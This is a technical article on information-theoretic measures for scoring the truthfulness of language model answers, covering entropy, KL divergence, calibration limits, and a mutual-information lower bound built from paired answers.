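# Information-theoretic scores for the truthfulness of language models without ground truth

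## What does it mean to score truthfulness as a distance between distributions?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, and some of those answers may be false. Researchers call a plausible false answer a *hallucination*. Many methods for catching hallucinations check the answer against an outside source, such as a search engine, but *uncertainty quantification* uses only the model itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine, which is to compute an uncertainty score for the question or the answer, choose a threshold,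 and flag everything that scores above it.

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, offers one way to define a truthfulness score. The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's fragments. The probabilities of all possible answers form the model's *response distribution*, Q. The probabilities with which a fully informed source would give each answer to the same question form the *reference distribution*, P. The score is the distance between Q and P.

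P need not sit on one answer. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" is an example from Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Here the reference gives "insulin" probability 1. For "Name a city in the UK", a perfectly informed source could answer London, Leeds, Cardiff or any of dozens of others, so P spreads over all of them and gives Dublin probability 0. (Different wordings of one answer count together, a grouping on which the score called semantic entropy also depends.)

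### Measuring spread and distance

A question with exactly two right answers keeps the arithmetic simple. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its test set: "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Suppose the reference gives "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" half the time each, while a model answers "Royalists" 90% of the time.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is. The formula is H(Q) = −Σ Q(y) ln Q(y), where the sum runs over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 50/50 split has entropy ln 2 = 0.693. The model's 90/10 split has −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325, and a model that always gave the same answer would have entropy 0.

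The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y)/P(y)]

The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is the average, weighted by Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under Q to its probability under P. In the example, that is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. Averaging under P gives the other order, D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. Because the order matters, "distance" is a slightly loose word for KL divergence. Still, KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal (Seldin, 2025, in the textbook *Machine Learning*).

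The two orders become infinite in different cases, because a positive probability divided by zero has an infinite logarithm. D(Q‖P) penalizes invented answers, and is infinite if the model gives any probability, even one in a million, to an answer the reference never gives, such as "Dublin". D(P‖Q) penalizes omissions, and is infinite if the model gives probability 0 to an answer the reference sometimes gives, such as "Cardiff".

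*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of answers. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each answer, here ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. Tulsiani (2025), in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, interprets it as a measure of how well the best possible test could distinguish the two distributions using a single sample.

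*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one random quantity tells you about another. It is a KL divergence, the distance from the actual distribution over pairs to the one the pairs would have if the two quantities were independent. For example, suppose two answers to the civil war question are each "Royalists" half the time. If they are independent, all four pairs have probability 0.25 and the mutual information is 0. If they agree 80% of the time, the matching pairs have probability 0.4 each and the mismatched pairs 0.1 each, so the mutual information is 0.8 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.193. If they always agree, the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.693.

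The table applies these measures to five models, three answering the civil war question and two answering the hormone question.

| Model's answers (Q) | Reference (P) | H(Q) | D(Q‖P) | D(P‖Q) | Total variation | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalists 50%, Parliamentarians 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Royalists 90%, Parliamentarians 10% | 50%, 50% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.40 | 0% |
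| Royalists 100% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.693 | ∞ | 0.50 | 0% |
| Insulin 50%, cortisol 50% | Insulin 100% | 0.693 | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Insulin 5%, cortisol 95% | Insulin 100% | 0.199 | ∞ | 3.00 | 0.95 | 95% |

### Why entropy alone cannot be the score

Entropy needs only Q, which anyone can sample, but it doesn't measure how close Q is to the reference. The models in the first and fourth rows both have entropy 0.693, although one matches the reference perfectly and the other is guessing between two hormones.

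Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread that remains because a question has several good answers, and no amount of learning removes it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the model's lack of knowledge. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a coin. A model may predict heads with probability 50% either because it has learned that the coin is fair or because it cannot tell whether the coin is biased towards heads or tails.

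With a reference in hand the split becomes exact. Tomov and colleagues start from the cross-entropy, −Σ P(y) ln Q(y), which is the average penalty a model pays when the reference supplies the answers and the penalty is the negative log of the probability the model gave them. Algebra breaks it into two parts:

−Σ P(y) ln Q(y) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The entropy of the reference is the aleatoric part and the KL divergence is the epistemic part. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply the same split to each token and note that other researchers put the two distributions in the opposite order. Either convention is defensible, but scores from the two cannot be compared.

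Tomov and colleagues prove that no other function of Q can succeed where entropy fails. For any response distribution Q over K answers, the reference P could equal Q, in which case the distance D(P‖Q) is 0. P could also put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under Q. That answer has probability at most 1/K under Q, so the distance would be at least ln K. Any score computed from Q alone is the same in both cases.

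Comparing several models also has this problem. A common ensemble score is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is high when the models disagree. If one model always answers "Royalists" and another always answers "Parliamentarians", the mutual information is at its maximum, ln 2, even though the average of the two models matches the reference exactly.

Entropy does work in one important setting, when the question has a single right answer. The reference distribution then puts all its probability on that answer, and D(P‖Q) reduces to −ln of the probability the model gives it. High entropy therefore guarantees a positive distance. With two possible answers, for example, an entropy of at least 0.325 means that neither has a probability above 0.9, so the distance is at least −ln 0.9 = 0.105. Low entropy usually goes with a small distance if the model is accurate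 on average, but it doesn't guarantee one, because the model can be confident in a wrong answer, as in the table's last row.

### From distance to false answers

A distance between distributions is not yet a statement about truth. The link takes two steps.

Let E be the set of all false answers to the question. Then Q(E) is the model's probability of answering falsely, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines as the model's error rate. Total variation distance is the largest difference between P and Q on any event, so Q(E) can exceed P(E) by at most that distance. If the reference never gives a false answer, P(E) = 0, and the model's probability of a false answer is at most the total variation distance.

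The second step is *Pinsker's inequality*, which holds for any two distributions and either order of the KL divergence: total variation is at most √(KL/2). Together:

Q(E) ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

With KL = 0.02 the limit is √0.01, or 10%. This is nearly exact as a bound on total variation, since a 60/40 split against a 50/50 reference has a KL divergence of 0.0201 and a total variation of 0.10. Because of the square root, lowering the limit from 10% to 1% requires a KL divergence a hundred times smaller, 0.0002. Pinsker's inequality is useless for large divergences, since at KL = 2 it limits a probability to 100%. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, under which total variation is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). At KL = 2 that gives 93%, which is informative but weak.

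If the reference is perfectly truthful, P(E) is exactly 0, and D(Q‖P) is infinite whenever the model gives any false answer a nonzero probability. Any finite value of D(Q‖P) therefore rules out false answers, and the 10% limit is far too cautious. D(P‖Q) stays finite in this case and gives a sharper limit than Pinsker's: Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−D(P‖Q)), or about 2% when the divergence is 0.02. The two hormone rows in the table meet this limit exactly. Pinsker's inequality is more useful when the reference is nearly but not perfectly truthful. If the reference errs 1% of the time and D(Q‖P) = 0.02, the model errs at most 11% of the time.

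### What upper and lower bounds can show

Nobody has P, so researchers try to prove upper or lower bounds on the distance. Because of the inequality, one kind of bound is much more useful than the other.

A proven upper bound on the KL divergence limits the share of false answers. If the divergence is at most 0.02, then by the chain above, the share of false answers in the model's output exceeds the share in the reference by at most 10 percentage points.

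A lower bound on the distance can serve only as a warning. A bound of 0.5 shows that the model departs from the reference, but the departure may be harmless. The model in the table's third row has D(Q‖P) = 0.693 but gives no false answers, because it just favours one of two true ones. Similarly, a model that always answered "London" to the question about UK cities would be far from the reference but perfectly truthful. Nor does a low bound show that the model is close to the reference, since a bound of 0.001 is consistent with a true distance of 3.

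A large divergence from the reference is the strongest warning of falsehood when a question has a single right answer, because every departure from the reference is then an error. In that case, the model's probability of answering falsely is Q(E) = 1 − e^(−D(P‖Q)), where P is the reference distribution and Q is the model's. If D(P‖Q) is at least 0.5, the model answers falsely at least 39% of the time. But this calculation requires knowing that the question has only one right answer, which can't be determined from Q.

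### What the reference may be

"Fully informed source" is a placeholder, and researchers fill it in differently.

Johnson and colleagues define P as the real process that produced the training answers, which could be human experts. In one of their experiments, more than 50 annotators labeled each image, and P was the share who chose each label. They call a response a *statistical hallucination* if it has zero probability under P, so a false claim that P sometimes produces doesn't count as one.

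Tomov and colleagues build P from human text. They count how often English Wikipedia mentions each candidate answer together with the question's keywords, then use a second model to check that the passage states the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They chose this reference because an ideal model with unlimited data would, they argue, converge to the distribution of its training text. Counting mentions makes the reference measurable, but it is an odd standard of truthfulness, because a model that named the two princesses equally often would be about 0.06 nats from it without ever answering wrongly.

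Bakman and colleagues define the true distribution as the behaviour of an ideal model with no gaps in its knowledge, and approximate it with the model being scored, given the best possible prompt. Both distributions therefore come from the same model, but the method assumes that a good enough prompt could bring out the right answers.

Human text is the easiest of these references to obtain, but it is also the least trustworthy. Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that the training distribution gives errors probability 0, but they acknowledge that a real training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". If the reference gives false answers any probability, the limit must include that probability as P(E).

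### Judging a score by how it ranks answers

Most published scores come with no bound, and researchers judge them by how well they sort wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

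AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. A score can therefore have a high AUROC even if its values have no meaning as distances, and a mathematically valid bound can have a low AUROC.

How well a score works also depends heavily on the questions. Tomov and colleagues measured this with a statistic similar to AUROC: the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the greater true distance from the reference. Across six models, semantic entropy reached 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having one right answer each. On their two sets of questions with several right answers, it fell to 0.52–0.59 and 0.57–0.67. The mutual information of a three-model ensemble fell from 0.85–0.87 on TriviaQA to 0.50–0.51 on the first of these two sets, about what guessing would give. On the most ambiguous questions,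 many scores ranked questions in the wrong direction.

Some of that collapse could come from noise in the Wikipedia counts, although the results were tested against random changes to the reference. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found a similar pattern without such counts in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They marked an answer right if it matched any of the valid answers and wrong otherwise, and six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. One of their ambiguous questions is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia". A model split between the two gets a high uncertainty score even though either answer is right.

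Goloburda and colleagues found more mixed results. They wrote 539 questions in three matched versions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. When several answers were valid, scores built from the model's own probabilities could beat scores that measure agreement between repeated answers, as expected if agreement scores treat variety as ignorance. But when they pooled all three versions, scores based only on agreement often performed best.

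## Why can the distance not be computed, and why do bounds take its place?

The scores that failed on ambiguous questions depend only on the response distribution. *Log loss*, which developers minimize when they train a language model, also depends on the reference. It estimates the cross-entropy from questions with answers supplied by the source that the model should imitate. If the distance between Q and P can be found in any ordinary test result, it can be found in log loss.

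### What log loss leaves open

The split of the cross-entropy for one question carries over to the average over many:

average log loss = average H(P) + average D(P‖Q)

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call the entropy term the irreducible loss and the KL term the reducible loss. No model's loss can fall below the irreducible loss, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies as the loss of the best possible predictor.

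A test measures only the sum. A loss of 2 nats could come from a perfect model whose questions each have about seven equally good answers, since ln 7.4 ≈ 2. It could also come from a model that is 2 nats from the reference on questions with one right answer each, so that it typically gives the right answer a probability of 13.5%. Any combination between these two extremes is also possible.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, illustrate this with a classic test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers are certain that "they" refers to the councilmen, while language models from around 2016 were split roughly evenly between the two groups. Because the human answer has entropy 0, the model's whole loss of ln 2 is distance. The same loss would contain no distance if human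 readers were also evenly split. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can separate the entropy from the distance using only a body of text; doing so requires asking people.

Log loss can still rank models, because the entropy of the reference is the same for every model and cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. A model with a loss of 1.8 is on average 0.2 nats closer to the reference than a model with a loss of 2.0 on the same questions. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) makes the same point about all *strictly proper scoring rules*, the penalties whose average is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probabilities. Such a rule can pick the better of two models but can't show whether it is good enough to use. The paper gives the example of the Brier score, which squares the errors instead of taking logarithms. A classifier that scores 0.15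 could have optimal probabilities or poor ones.

Researchers have estimated the entropy floor for ordinary text, but only as ranges, and an average over text doesn't give the distance for a single question.

### Why calibration does not settle it

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the events it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% happen. A calibrated forecaster can still disagree with the reference, as the coin example from Johnson and colleagues shows. The table shows a predictor that gives heads a probability of 50% on every flip, first with a fair coin and then with pairs of oppositely biased coins that it can't tell apart. The two coins in a pair appear equally often.

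| Coins being flipped | Share of heads | Log loss | Entropy of the reference | D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fair coin | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One coin with 90% heads, one with 10% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| One coin that always lands heads, one that never does | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

In all three cases, the predictor is perfectly calibrated and has the same log loss. Calibration compares a forecast with the average outcome over all inputs that received that forecast, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical example in which a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, and 60% of them have it. But everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, while only 20% of another subgroup does.

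This hidden error is called *grouping loss*. Added to calibration loss, the error that calibration tests measure, it gives the distance D(P‖Q) averaged over questions. Grouping loss can be very large even in a calibrated model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model is fully calibrated if it ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word with its overall frequency in the language. They also recalibrated real models. For the small character-level models they trained themselves, this reduced the loss by less than 1% of the estimated distance from the reference, so nearly all of that distance was grouping loss.

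Better calibration can come with a larger grouping loss. In one case from *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), standard recalibration of a language model's confidence scores improved the Brier score and the calibration loss, but the grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure part of the grouping loss by taking all the cases with the same score and dividing them by some other feature. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 70% to a set of cases, and the event happens 60% of the time in one half of the set and 80% in the other. The average KL divergence of those two rates from 70% is 0.024 nats, which is a lower bound on the distance. The distance could be much larger, because the cases within each half may also differ from one another. If every individual outcome were certain, it would be 0.611 nats, the full entropy of a 70/30 split.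 Dividing the cases more finely can raise the lower bound but doesn't reduce the upper bound.

### One answer per question

Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that no analysis of the same data can do better without making assumptions about the reference.

The theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, yes and no. For each question, the source has a true probability of answering yes. A statistician sees n questions with one answer each and must give an interval for the true probability on a new question. The interval must contain the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the source's probabilities are. This requirement is mild because the 90% is an average over new questions, so the procedure may fail badly on some of them.

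Barber shows that if questions never repeat, the average length of the intervals has a floor that doesn't depend on n. The floor is 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5 for every question, 0.75 when it is 0.8, and 0.5 when it is 0.9. A method that ignores the data can match the floor of 0.9 by reporting the entire range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. The floor is zero only when the source always gives the same answer to the same question.

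The distance cannot be computed because two very different sources can produce the same data. The first answers yes to each question at random with probability 0.5. The second always repeats the same answer to a given question, which a coin flip fixed in advance. Someone who asks each question only once cannot tell the sources apart, because both answer yes to about half the questions, with no pattern. Yet the true probability of a yes is 0.5 for every question with the first source and either 0 or 1 with the second. An interval that reliably contains the true probability for the second source must usually reach 0 or 1, and because the data look the same, it must usually do so for the first source too.

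Barber's proof builds the second source from a long fixed list of M questions. The chance that n random draws from the list include a repeat is at most n²/M. For a thousand draws from a billion questions, that is at most 0.1%, and M can be as large as needed.

Assuming that similar questions have similar probabilities would let a statistician average over neighbouring questions and use classical methods to get intervals that shrink as the data grow. But this assumption is unreliable for language. For example, "Is 7919 prime?" and "Is 7917 prime?" differ by one digit and have opposite answers.

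Written questions also differ from Barber's setting in a more helpful way, because people do ask the same thing twice. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) works out how much repetition is needed for short intervals. The answer depends on M, the number of distinct questions that account for most of the probability. If M is far above n², hardly any question repeats and the earlier result applies. If M is far below n², short intervals are possible, and their length scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). A million draws from a hundred million equally likely questions would contain about 5,000 matching pairs, although most of the questions would never appear. The paper's procedure takes any predictor and uses the repeated questions to estimate its squared error. Knowing in advance how often each question comes up doesn't lower the paper's limit on interval length.

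So the obstacle is having a single answer per question, and Johnson and colleagues get past it by collecting answers in pairs.

### Two worlds and the smallest possible distance

A score computed from the model alone uses less information than Barber's statistician, who has data from the source. Tomov and colleagues prove that no such score can recover the distance, and their proof needs only two possible references.

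If a model splits evenly between answers A and B, D(P‖Q) is 0 if the reference also splits evenly and ln 2 if the reference always gives A. The model's entropy, its token probabilities and the agreement between its repeated answers are the same in both cases, so the distance cannot be computed from them.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) apply a version of this argument to honesty. Their example asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to give the conclusion if the study exists, and to decline if neither the study nor the researcher exists. A model whose response probabilities depend only on the question can't give each response more than half the time. The best compromise is an even split, which leaves the model ln 2 from the reference in either case.

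As a remedy, Mason and Anand propose publishing the entropy of each token along with the text. In their experiments, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757, better than any score based on the text alone. But token entropy also comes from the model, so it is the same in both worlds for a fixed model. The method works to the extent that training has made high entropy coincide with error. Mason and Anand argue that standard training does this, but that claim about trained models doesn't bound the distance for any particular question.

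Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Position* (ICML 2026) argues that most uncertainty scores for language models measure how consistent the answers are with one another, so a model that keeps repeating the same false answer gets a low uncertainty score. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the term "algebraic trap" for methods that derive both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a single predicted distribution. The two estimates then rise and fall together, although the quantities they are supposed to measure are independent.

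None of this rules out bounds. Call a reference *admissible* if nothing known about the question excludes it. A lower bound on the distance has to hold for every admissible reference, including the nearest one, so its value can be at most

min D(P‖Q), taken over all admissible P

The same reasoning applies to D(Q‖P). An upper bound, likewise, can't be smaller than the distance to the farthest admissible reference.

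If nothing is known about the reference P, it could equal the model's distribution Q, so the best guaranteed lower bound on the distance is zero, which holds for any divergence. The upper bounds are also uninformative. For the model split evenly between A and B, D(P‖Q) could be as large as ln 2 and D(Q‖P) could be infinite.

Restricting the reference can give a positive lower bound on the distance. Suppose the source is known to give one of the two answers at least 90% of the time. The nearest allowed reference to the evenly split model is then a 90/10 split, so D(P‖Q) must lie between 0.368 and 0.693. If the question has exactly one right answer, the minimum is −ln of the highest probability that the model gives to any answer. For the evenly split model, this is ln 2, which is the exact distance. For the model that answered "cortisol" 95% of the time when the right hormone was insulin, the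 minimum is only 0.051, while the true distance is 3.00. The bound is valid there but nearly useless, because the nearest allowed reference is one in which cortisol is correct.

A false restriction gives a false bound. If the model and the reference both split evenly between Royalists and Parliamentarians, the distance between them is zero, but assuming that one answer has at least 90% of the reference probability would give a lower bound of 0.368 nats. Existing scores depend on a restriction of this kind more than their users may realize. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe a 2025 proof that agreement-based and ensemble scores are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues found that such scores perform well under the same assumption.

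One can also restrict how a reference's answers relate to each other without restricting any single answer. A fully informed source that answers the same question repeatedly has no reason to let one answer influence the next, so a model whose repeated answers depend on one another is a positive distance from every admissible reference.

The alternative to a restriction is more data of the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case in which a hidden coin flip fixes the label of one input, and the training data contain no information about the flip. The uncertainty about that label stays at ln 2 however large the training set grows, but a single labelled example of that input removes it.

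### Too many strings to add up

Even if the reference were available as a second program that returned P(y) for any answer y, the distance would be hard to compute.

The probability of the next word given the earlier ones is typically efficient to compute, as *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) notes, so finding the probability of a given 20-token answer only requires multiplying 20 such numbers. But the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Even for five tokens there are about 3 × 10^23 strings, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about ten million years.

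Sampling avoids the full sum. One can draw answers from the model and average ln [Q(y)/P(y)] over them, and this average approaches D(Q‖P) as the sample grows. But a sample can easily miss rare answers. If a model names Dublin as a UK city once in a million answers, D(Q‖P) is infinite, yet a sample of a thousand answers has a 99.9% chance of not containing Dublin, and the estimate from such a sample may look normal.

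Grouping answers by meaning adds another sum. The probability that the model answers "Leeds" includes the probabilities of "It's Leeds", "Leeds, in Yorkshire" and unlimited other wordings. Nobody can list them all, so even a single value Q(y) for a grouped answer has to be estimated from a sample. A score meant to be a guaranteed bound must therefore allow for the answers the sample missed.

### What can be added

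Researchers have tried four kinds of additional information, only some of which lead to bounds. A score based on a stand-in reference is usually an approximation, but disagreement between several models gives a bound. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define the disagreement as the amount by which pooling the models' predictions lowers the average loss. The entropy of the reference cancels in that subtraction, so the models' average distance from the reference equals their disagreement plus the pooled prediction's distance from the reference. The average distance is therefore at least as large as the disagreement, but the disagreement does not reveal errors that all the models share.

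| Route | What it adds to the response distribution | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between a model's own answers | The requirement that a fully informed source's repeated answers be independent | The distance, from below |
| Paired training data | Two independent answers from the source to each question | The error in the model's probabilities, from above, with a stated probability of being right |
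| Stand-in references | A computable substitute for P, such as the pooled prediction of several models | Usually nothing; disagreement between models bounds their average distance from below |
| Other respondents | Answers to the same questions from other people or models | Nothing |

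## What does dependence between a model's own answers reveal?

Two informed people who answer the same question in separate rooms don't influence each other. If both have to name a UK city, learning that the first said "Leeds" gives no reason to change the probability that the second says "Cardiff". The probability of any pair of answers is then the product of two separate probabilities, and a distribution over pairs with this property is a *product distribution*. So the reference for pairs has a known form even when nobody knows how often informed people say "Leeds". (One person asked twice might repeat the first answer out of habit, so the reference has to be two separate people, or one person with no memory of the first answer.)

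A model whose answers depend on one another can't match any such reference. The coins from the calibration example show why dependence might also be a sign of ignorance. One predictor has the information that its coin is fair. Another has a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, but no information about which. Both give heads a 50% chance on the first flip. After one head, the first predictor should stay at 50%, but the second should raise its forecast to 82%. The mutual information between two flips is therefore 0 for the first predictor and 0.222 nats for the second.

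### From independence to a lower bound

Let Q(x, y) be the probability that the model answers x first and y second. Adding up over all second answers gives Q1, the distribution of the first answer alone, and adding up over all first answers gives Q2. Let P1 and P2 be the reference distributions for the two answers, so that the reference probability of the pair is P1(x)P2(y). The logarithm inside the KL divergence then splits into three:

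ln [Q(x,y) / (P1(x)P2(y))] = ln [Q(x,y) / (Q1(x)Q2(y))] + ln [Q1(x)/P1(x)] + ln [Q2(y)/P2(y)]

On the right, Q1(x) and Q2(y) each appear once above and once below the line, so they cancel. Averaging both sides under Q gives a textbook identity:

D(Q‖P1×P2) = I(Q) + D(Q1‖P1) + D(Q2‖P2)

Here I(Q) is the mutual information between the model's two answers. The other two terms contain the unknown reference, but neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound:

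D(Q‖P1×P2) ≥ I(Q)

The right-hand side depends only on the model, so evaluating it does not require knowing which answers are right, how many there are, or how the reference divides its probability among them.

Independence alone can't give a better bound. If P1 equals Q1 and P2 equals Q2, the last two terms of the identity are zero and the distance is exactly I(Q). So when independence is the only restriction on the reference, mutual information is the distance from the model to the nearest admissible reference.

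The same algebra works for any number of answers. For n answers, a quantity called *total correlation* takes the place of mutual information:

T(Q) = H(Q1) + … + H(Qn) − H(Q)

Total correlation is the sum of the mutual information between the first answer and the second, between the first two and the third, and so on. None of these terms is negative, so adding answers never lowers the bound. But the distance being bounded also accumulates as answers are added. A model that picks one of two answers by a coin flip and then keeps repeating it has a total correlation of 0.693 nats over two answers and 2.77 over five, so scores from sequences of different lengths aren't comparable.

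### A worked example

Suppose a question has two true answers, A and B, and the model's pairs have these probabilities: 0.45 for A then A, 0.45 for B then B, and 0.05 for each of the two mixed pairs. Each answer taken alone is A half the time, so independent answers would give every pair a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is

I(Q) = 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

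If the reference gives A and B half the time each, the distance is also 0.368 and the bound is exact. If the reference instead gives A 90% of the time, the score stays the same, but each of the two answers adds 0.511 to the distance, bringing it to 1.39.

The table compares this model with five others. C is a false answer that the reference never gives.

| Model's two answers | Score, I(Q) | Distance if the reference is 50% A, 50% B | Distance if the reference is 90% A, 10% B |
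|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random, independently | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| A or B at random, then the same again 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1.39 |
| A or B at random, then always the same | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.71 |
| A or B at random, then always the other | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.71 |
| Always A | 0 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| Always C | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The models in the first and last rows both score 0, although one can match the reference perfectly and the other gives only false answers. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either answer, and a model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, so its score must be 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all sampled answers had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the model, such as other models' answers.

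The table gives the distance between distributions over pairs of answers. This is the sum of the distance of the model's first answer from the reference and the average distance of its second answer given the first. For the model in the second row and a 50/50 reference, the first part is 0, so all 0.368 nats come from the second answer, which tends to match the first. A positive score therefore does not imply any minimum distance on the question as users ask it. It implies only that at least one of the two parts is half the score or more, here 0.184. It also does not show that any answer is false, since every answer in this row is true.

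The order of the arguments in the divergence also matters. In the reverse order, D(P1×P2‖Q), the nearest independent reference to the same model gives one of the two answers 75% of the time and is 0.498 nats away. Mutual information is still a valid lower bound on this distance in this example, but no longer equals it.

### Where the pairs come from

A language model has one response distribution, Q, for each prompt. Sending the same prompt twice gives two independent draws from Q, so their mutual information is exactly zero no matter how well informed the model is, though a small sample may show some dependence by chance. Drawing more answers only estimates Q more precisely, and Tomov and colleagues proved that no score computed from Q alone can recover the distance.

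In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed putting the first answer into the prompt and asking again. Because the prompt has changed, the model's probabilities can change too. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the method to computer programs and describe it step by step:

1. Ask the question, sample several answers, and record their probabilities.
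2. Append each sampled answer in turn to the original question, ask again, and record how probable each answer is now.
3. Group the answers by meaning and add up the probabilities within each group.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given the first. The products form the joint distribution.
5. Compute the mutual information of that joint distribution.

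For example, suppose a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and says "Royalists" half the time. It says "Royalists" 90% of the time when that answer is already in the prompt, but only 10% when "Parliamentarians" is there instead. The pair "Royalists, Royalists" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the score is 0.368, as in the worked example.

Measuring dependence between pairs of answers takes the fewest prompts. Sharma and David sampled five programs for each problem, so pairs require five follow-up prompts per problem. Extending the same method to triples would require another 25.

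Tomov and colleagues describe this score as the only one in their tests designed for questions with several answers. It depends on the model's behaviour under several prompts, so it isn't a function of Q, and their proof as stated doesn't cover it. The argument behind the proof still applies to the distance on the plain question, because changing the reference doesn't change how a given model behaves under any prompt.

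Implementing the method also weakens its guarantee. Sharma and David rescale the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1, which leaves out every answer outside the sample. The version in Kang and colleagues' survey uses two small constants inside the logarithm to allow for unseen answers. This gives an estimate, which needs its own error analysis before it can be called a bound.

Long answers can also have probabilities too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. This happened in Sharma and David's tests, where the programs ran to about 200 tokens, so they divided the log-probability of each program by its length. This makes the calculation possible, but it replaces the model's distribution with a much flatter one. Even an exact calculation would then bound the flatter distribution's distance from the reference instead of the model's own distance.

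### Why grouping answers by meaning is safe

The third step of the method counts "Leeds" and "It's Leeds" as the same answer. This discards detail, which can only make the proven bound smaller, so the bound still holds.

The reason is the *data-processing inequality*. The KL divergence between two distributions over answers equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over groups, plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part is never negative, so grouping never increases a divergence. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, and independent answers remain independent after grouping. Therefore

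I(groups) ≤ I(answers) ≤ D(Q‖P1×P2)

The identity also applies to the grouped distributions, so the grouped score is a lower bound on the distance between meanings as well as between exact wordings.

Grouping answers by meaning can remove a large amount of harmless dependence. Suppose a model answers "London" or "It's London", each half the time, and copies the style of any answer already in the prompt. The mutual information between its answers is ln 2, or about 0.693, when computed over exact wordings, but 0 when computed over meanings.

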